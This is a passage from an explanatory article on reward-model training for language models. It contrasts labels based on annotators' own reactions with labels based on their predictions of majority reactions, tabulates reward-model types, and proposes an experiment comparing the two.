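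Developers could use group-prediction labels to train a reward model that gives a separate score for each group, such as French users. The scores would reflect annotators' mistaken beliefs about each group. For example, Republicans and Independents agreed about what offends Democrats, but both were wrong.

Asking annotators for their own reactions doesn't guarantee good results for everyone either. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), algorithms that predict individual annotators' labels worked better for people who agreed more with others. Having more labels from a person made no significant difference. The people who disagree most with others, and so have the most to gain from a personal score, may therefore be the hardest to model.

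| Reward model | Labels it needs | What happens with most-people labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single score (Bradley-Terry) | One choice per pair | A yes-or-no question exaggerates gaps; percentages don't |
| Mean and spread (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | One choice per pair, from many people | Spread reflects uncertainty about the majority |
| Mean and spread (Zhang and colleagues) | Several people's choices per pair, with ties and strength | Same problem |
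| Distribution of ratings (Zhang and colleagues) | Several people's ratings per response | Annotators would have to predict the whole distribution |
| Personalised (Cai and colleagues) | Several choices from each user, linked to that user | Doesn't work |

The last three of these require a developer to keep individual labels instead of merging them into a majority vote or an average. This is one reason Xu and colleagues want such labels published.

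### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one reward model on annotators' own reactions and another on their judgments of how most people would react to the same items, then compared the two models. Claims about how the question affects a trained reward model are therefore inferences from the formula and from studies of related problems.

Some existing data mixes the two questions. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), annotators on Mechanical Turk compared pairs of videos and chose the one they thought other workers on the site would find more pleasant. If they were uncertain, the instructions told them to choose the one they found more pleasant themselves. Annotators are presumably most uncertain about videos that divide people, so they may have reported their own feelings on the pairs where the answers to the two questions should differ most.

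A proper test would randomly assign annotators to say which response they prefer, which one most people would prefer, or what percentage of people would prefer each. The researchers would spend the same amount on each set of labels, train a reward model on each, and compare the models' predictions with a survey of users on new pairs. They would compare the predicted percentages as well as the winners, after rescaling each model's scores so that multiplying them all by the same number didn't count as an error. With 100 representative users per pair, the survey's measured share would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to tell a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.
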